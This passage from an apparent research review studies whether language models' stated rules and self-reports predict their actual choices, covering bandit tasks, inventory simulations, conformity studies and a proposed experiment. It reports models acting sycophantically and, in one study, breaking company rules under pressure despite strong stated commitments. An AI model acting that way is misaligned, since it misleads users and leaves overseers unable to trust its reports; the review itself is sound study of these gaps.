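An experiment closer to the human studies would have a model make 100 choices and then state its weights, all in a single conversation. A second model, ideally one nearly identical to the first, would read the full text and estimate the first model's weights. Both would have the same written evidence, so any advantage for the first model would have to come from something not in the text.

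## Whether a model follows the rule it states over a sequence of choices

A model can state a rule, work out which action follows from it and then take a different one. This is easiest to see in tasks with many choices in a row, because researchers can compare the stated rule with the action at every step.

In a bandit task, a player repeatedly picks one of several options whose average payoffs are unknown. Suppose there are five buttons. Red has paid 0.5, green has averaged 0.27 over two tries, blue has paid 0.1, orange has lost 0.5, and the player has never pressed yellow. A greedy player presses red again because it has the highest average so far, while a player who wants to learn more presses yellow.

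The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, balances these two aims. A common version gives each option $i$ the score

$$\text{score}_i = \text{average payoff}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_i}}$$

where $t$ is the number of choices so far and $n_i$ is how often the player has tried that option. Options with few tries get a large bonus, and an untried option takes priority over all the others. Here the rule picks yellow.

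Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, told Google's Gemma 2 27B to write out the UCB rule, calculate the scores and then act on them. The model played 64 versions of the game for 50 steps each. Its calculation identified the right button 87% of the time. But when the calculation was right, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time and made the greedy choice 58% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 64% for the greedy choice, so the exact figures are uncertain.)

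Under the researchers' definitions, a greedy choice can differ from the UCB choice only if the model has never tried the highest-scoring button. So in these cases, the model had just calculated that it should try a new button, but it pressed a familiar one. Overall, the model's correct calculations predicted its choice about one time in five. When the researchers had the model try every button at the start, it almost matched UCB.

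Gemma 2 dates from 2024 and is weak by current standards. The researchers also chose the rule, so the experiment tests whether the model can follow a rule, not whether it can report its own habits.

### Naming a problem and acting on it

Newer models show a related gap in a more realistic task. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had four models manage an electronics importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. Six conditions, such as port congestion and customer demand, changed over time, and the models saw only noisy signs of them. The models had to explain each weekly order in writing, and another language model recorded which problems the explanation named.

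Deb and Krishnan turned each run's total cost into a skill score:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{cost of a simple rule} - \text{cost of the model}}{\text{cost of the simple rule} - \text{cost of the reference program}}$$

The simple rule tops up stock to a fixed level without using the signs. The reference program receives the same signs as the model and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, but it is also given the true probabilities behind the simulation. In one run, the simple rule cost \$9,101, the reference program \$6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 \$8,539, which gives the model a skill score of 0.26.

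| Model | Hidden problems named | Skill score | Shortage in weeks with a correct diagnosis | Shortage in problem weeks without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% | 19% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% | 11% |

All four models identified most problems, usually in the week they began, but two of them did worse than a rule that ignores the signs of a problem. In the scenarios with long disruptions, 34% to 43% of the weeks in which a model diagnosed the problem correctly still ended in a shortage. This doesn't mean that diagnosis made things worse, because the problems that models noticed tended to be the severe ones, and a shortage can result from an order placed weeks earlier.

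The models also erred in opposite directions. GPT-5.4 often did too little. In 87% of the scenarios with a spike in freight prices, it never locked in a rate, although it mentioned the spikes in its explanations. DeepSeek overreacted to a two-week canal closure. It locked in freight rates for four weeks, flew in stock and ordered 80 more units, when it was selling about 20 a week and already had 117 on the way.

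These results concern whether a model acts well on the information it has, which is slightly different from whether its explanation predicts its choice. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 had no stock left but ordered nothing, and its stated reason was that 104 units were already in transit. Those units were stuck behind congestion the model had identified. The decision was poor, but it followed from the stated reason, so a reader of the explanation could have predicted it. GPT-5.4's mentions of freight prices were less useful for prediction because they described the situation but not what the model would do about it.

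### Wrong reports and poor execution

When a model's stated rule is "I follow the majority" but it takes the exit fewer people chose, the report may be wrong. The model may actually follow the last person, for example. The report could also be right if the model miscounted, or if it counted correctly but failed to act on the count.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found both kinds of failure in three open models. In one game, the model repeatedly chose A or B against an opponent who picked A with a fixed, unknown probability. They trained simple classifiers to estimate that probability from the model's internal activations, and asked the model for its own estimate. The classifiers did better than the models' stated answers on four of the five hidden facts tested across three games, so the models' reports left out information present in their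 activations.

The researchers then calculated the best action given each estimate of the opponent's play. Suppose A pays 6 if the opponent plays A and 2 otherwise, while B pays 3 if the opponent plays A and 5 otherwise. If the opponent plays A 70% of the time, A earns 4.8 on average and B earns 3.6, so A is best. Acting on the estimates decoded from the models' activations would have earned more than the models' own play in about 95% of games. Acting on the estimates that the models stated in words would also usually have earned more, so inaccurate reports were not the only problem.

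Part of the failure came from a preference for the letter A. When A was the better action, the models often gave it a probability above 90%, but when B was better, they gave B a much lower probability. The preference stayed with the letter when the researchers changed the order of the options. Newer models do better, though the problem hasn't disappeared. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between belief and action largely closed in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

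In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They highlight three cases in which the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and went that way anyway. Three cases are too few to show how common this is, but the researchers also tracked which move the model favoured while it was reasoning. The favoured move changed 682 times, and any of the model's six reports about the grid became right or wrong at the same time in only 14 of those changes (2.1%), so most changes did not come from correcting a mistaken report.

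Written reasoning seemed to bring the model's actions closer to its beliefs. Okcu and colleagues decoded the model's beliefs from its activations and estimated how much value it lost by not taking the best move given those beliefs. The loss fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. The size of the improvement is uncertain, however, because they had to infer from the model's moves what it valued, and the resulting formula predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after it. Guessing among the four directions would be right 25% of the time.

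### Rules that require randomness

Some rules require a player to be unpredictable. If a guard can inspect only one of four servers, and an attacker has studied the guard's habits, the best policy is to pick a server at random, inspecting each a quarter of the time. The attacker then succeeds 75% of the time whichever server they choose. If the guard inspects one server less often, the attacker can succeed more often by choosing it.

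*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) tested three Gemini models in 1,024 separate conversations each. The prompt asked the model to choose which of four servers to inspect, and to select each with equal probability. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C 70% of the time and server B 30%, and almost never inspected the other two. An attacker who knew the pattern would succeed 96.6% to 99.9% of the time, depending on the model.

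The models could state the right policy, but each conversation was separate, so they couldn't balance a choice against earlier ones. The sampling software adds randomness, but not necessarily in the intended proportions, and changing the temperature did not correct them. Some of the bias came from the position of the options, since reordering a list of actions changed which one a model chose most often. The models did much better at equal-probability choices when the prompt listed all their previous choices, and the strongest models could also convert a random number supplied in the prompt into a choice with the right probability.

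A model that intends to follow the majority two-thirds of the time might therefore follow it in every conversation. Its report would describe its intention correctly but predict its behaviour poorly. A report that only describes existing behaviour, such as "I take the majority's exit in about two-thirds of conversations", avoids this problem because the model doesn't have to produce the proportion deliberately.

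### When the statement changes the choice

A model's statement can also match its choice because the statement was still in the context window and influenced the choice.

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, measured this effect by comparing reports and choices from the same conversation with those from separate conversations. They asked 11 models about specific intentions, such as whether they would turn over cards carefully in a particular card game, and gave them a broad personality questionnaire for comparison. The models then did four tasks. Three involved behaviour that people can control deliberately: risk-taking in the card game, sycophancy, and honesty about confidence. The fourth measured implicit bias, such as linking social groups with stereotypes.

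| Task | Report and behaviour, same conversation | Report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour with and without the report in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

All the figures are correlations, and the reports are about specific intentions. In a shared conversation, the average over the three deliberate tasks was 0.40, within the range found for people's intentions and behaviour. The broad questionnaire did not predict behaviour in either setting, with correlations of at most 0.07. For sycophancy, the correlation between reported intentions and behaviour disappeared in separate conversations. The models' reports about sycophancy were fairly consistent between the two settings (0.59), but their behaviour was not (last column). Kocielnik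 and colleagues conclude that the models tended to adopt whatever policy the questionnaire had asked them to evaluate, without being told to.

The correlation also varied widely between models. Over all the tasks, it ranged in a shared conversation from 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku (0.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.66), still had a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations. Qwen 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14, so its result in the shared conversation would have been a misleading guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

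These correlations are only loosely comparable with those from studies of people, which usually correlate reports and behaviour across individuals. Here each correlation covers 54 runs of one model with different temperatures, random seeds, instructions and questionnaire versions. It shows whether reports and behaviour vary together from run to run, but it doesn't show whether the model accurately reports how often it gives in.

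Okcu and colleagues stopped gpt-oss-20b partway through its reasoning and added a sentence saying that its second-favourite move was correct. If the model had given its eventual choice a probability below 70%, its favourite always switched to the suggested move. Even when that probability was 95% or more, it switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed the favourite in only 9.6% of cases. The researchers wrote these sentences, so the effect of a model's own statement may be weaker.

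A less specific statement may have little effect on a model's choices. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked models to rank 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, by choosing between pairs of them. They then put each model's own ranking into its instructions before giving it moral dilemmas. Adding the ranking did not reliably bring the models' choices closer to it, and it moved the Claude models' choices further away. A ranking of 16 values is less specific than a statement like "the correct move is left" because it doesn't specify what to do in a particular dilemma.

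### How the answer format affects the match

The agreement between reports and choices also depends on which answers the researchers allow. Mahajan and colleagues compared 24 models' stated rankings of values with the values implied by their choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When the models had to pick one side in both the ranking and the dilemmas, the correlation varied widely between models. It generally rose when they could answer "depends" or "equal preference" in the ranking only, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B.

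A model that is forced to choose can appear to have a preference when it has almost none. When the researchers allowed neutral answers, they ignored those answers, which left only the comparisons in which the model took a side. The higher correlation therefore applies only to preferences a model expresses when it is free to stay neutral.

When neutral answers to the dilemmas were allowed, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. Some models gave neutral answers nearly every time, which left few choices from which to work out a ranking. The low correlations are therefore weak evidence that the models contradicted themselves.

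A question can also be so easy to answer favourably that every model gives the same answer. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, 2026) asked three models how they would handle a conflict between company policy and pressure to break it. The models then faced such a conflict in one of 12 regulated fields and received a message challenging their decision. Another model rated the stated commitment to the rules at least 4 out of 5 in all 5,760 runs.

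| Model | Average stated commitment | Followed the rules under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.90 | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 4.94 | 94.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.98 | 97.1% |

The statements were usually true, but they couldn't be used to identify the 3% to 6% of runs in which a model broke the rules. Always predicting compliance would have been right just as often. Ranking the three models by average commitment gives the right order, but the differences are tiny, and a random ordering would be right one time in six.

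The commitment stayed in the context window while the model decided, so even a strong statement in the same conversation did not guarantee that the model would follow it. Kang and colleagues suggest that asking about the specific scenario might produce more varied and more useful answers.

### How models respond to other people's choices

Several studies have measured how language models respond to a majority or to the most recent event, but none used the exit scene.

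*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 13 models chose and recommended unfamiliar songs from their titles and lyrics. Each model played the role of thousands of listeners, one after another. Only some listeners saw how many recommendations each song had already received. On average, seeing these counts shifted the models' overall pattern of recommendations about nine times as much as in an earlier experiment on people's music downloads, or four times as much when the list also put the most popular songs first.

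GPT-5 came close to the human level when the list was in order of popularity, while the small Gemma 3 4B shifted more than eight times as far as people did. Models designed to reason before answering generally followed the crowd less. The human experiment used different songs and a different task, so these comparisons are rough. The listeners also saw only totals, so the results don't show whether a model would follow the majority or the last person.

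*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that ten other participants often influenced a model no more than five did. This fits a rule of following the most popular answer better than a rule that depends on the size of its lead. The models also conformed much more readily to answers close to their own.

Older results are mixed. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), Llama 3 70B's conformity fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when the number of agreeing agents dropped from six to three. That drop fits either rule, because three of the six other agents were no longer a majority. Qwen2 72B conformed more when one of the six disagreed with the rest (39.9%) than when all six agreed (30.0%).

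Models are less likely to follow a majority that is clearly wrong. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people went along with a group's obvious mistake 32% of the time. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that models able to answer most of the test questions on their own followed a wrong majority about 5% to 10% of the time. The choice between exits in the route experiment has no right answer, so a model has less reason to go against the majority there.

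In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), models chose repeatedly between options and saw the payoffs. Their choices usually depended on the latest outcome, while people took more of their past experience into account. These were outcomes of the model's own choices, so it is only a guess that a model would also give more weight to the last pedestrian than people did.

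A model might appear to follow the majority only because one letter occurs more often in the prompt. When Schmied and colleagues repeated one action many times in a bandit game's history, the smallest Gemma 2 model chose that action 96% of the time, even when it gave low rewards. The 27B model chose it only 14% of the time.

### A proposed model version of the route experiment

The proposed experiment would give several language models text versions of the sequences that Sigalou and colleagues showed people. All results in the examples below are invented.

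In those sequences, most of the eleven pedestrians and most of the last three always favour the same exit, so the test needs at least two new sequences. The table shows one original sequence and two new ones.

| Sequence | Exit most people took | Exit most of the last three took | Last person's exit | Majority's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B B A B A A B A A B (original) | A | A | B | 1 |
| A A B A A B A A B B A (new) | A | B | A | 3 |
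| A A A B A A A A A A B (new) | A | A | B | 7 |

A model that uses the size of the lead should choose A more often in the last sequence than in the first. Each of the six sequences (four original and two new) would also appear with A and B swapped to cancel out any preference for a letter, making 12 scenes in total. In another control, the same letters would describe something other than people, such as which of two lights flashed. If a model still picked the more common letter, it might only be copying the text.

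Each model would choose 200 times per scene, each time in a new conversation, for a total of 2,400 choices. At 200 samples, the standard error of a percentage is at most about 3.5 points if the samples are independent. Repeated answers to one prompt are all affected by its particular wording, so using ten wordings of each scene 20 times each would be better than using one wording 200 times.

Other new conversations would collect the reports and checks:

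- The model states its rule in its own words.
- It forecasts how often it would choose A in 100 new conversations, separately for each scene.
- It says which exit most people took and which the last person took.
- It states its rule and then chooses, so that researchers can see whether asking changes the choice.

Asking a model for forecasts in percentages lets it report a mixture of rules. It is also less likely than asking about commitment to get the same answer from every model.

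Suppose a model says it follows the majority, but chooses A in 15%, 90% and 20% of samples for the three sequences in the table. If it counts correctly, its report is wrong, and it is following the last person instead. Suppose another model reports the same rule, chooses A in 60%, 90% and 98% of samples, and miscounts the six-to-five sequence about 40% of the time. Its report is probably right, but it has trouble carrying out the rule.

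A third model might state that it picks the majority's exit two-thirds of the time, but pick it every time. The researchers could then put a random number in each prompt and explain how to use it. If the model then picked the majority's exit about two-thirds of the time, it had the right rule but couldn't produce the randomness itself.

For the observer control, other models, including at least one closely related to the model under test, would forecast the same choices from the same scenes. Suppose a model chooses A in 90%, 60% and 95% of samples across three scenes and forecasts 80%, 70% and 85%. Its average error is 10 points. If the related model forecasts 65%, 60% and 75%, its average error is 15 points, so the first model has predicted its own choices more accurately. The researchers should also compare both models' forecasts with two simpler ones, the tested model's overall rate of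 choosing the majority's exit and the average behaviour of the other models.

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| A model's own forecasts beat its relative's and both simpler forecasts | Its reports contain information about that model in particular |
| Its relative's forecasts are equally good, and both beat the overall rate | The reports draw on general knowledge of how models choose |
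| Reports match choices only within one conversation, and asking changes the choices | The statement influences the choice |
| Models that report following the majority do so more than others, but their own forecasts are poor | Reports are informative on average but unreliable for any one model |
| No forecast beats the overall rate | The reports don't help to predict choices |

More than one of these could be true. A model might have some information about itself and still change its behaviour after stating a rule.

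Comparisons between models would need many models. With 12 models, even a correlation of 0.5 between reported and actual majority-following would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.10 to 0.83. The forecasts for a single model don't have this problem, because each model makes thousands of choices.

People could also do all 12 scenes, which would supply the repeated choices per person that the original experiment lacked. Unlike a model in a new conversation, they would remember earlier scenes, so the fairest comparison would be to ask people for their forecasts before they see any scenes.
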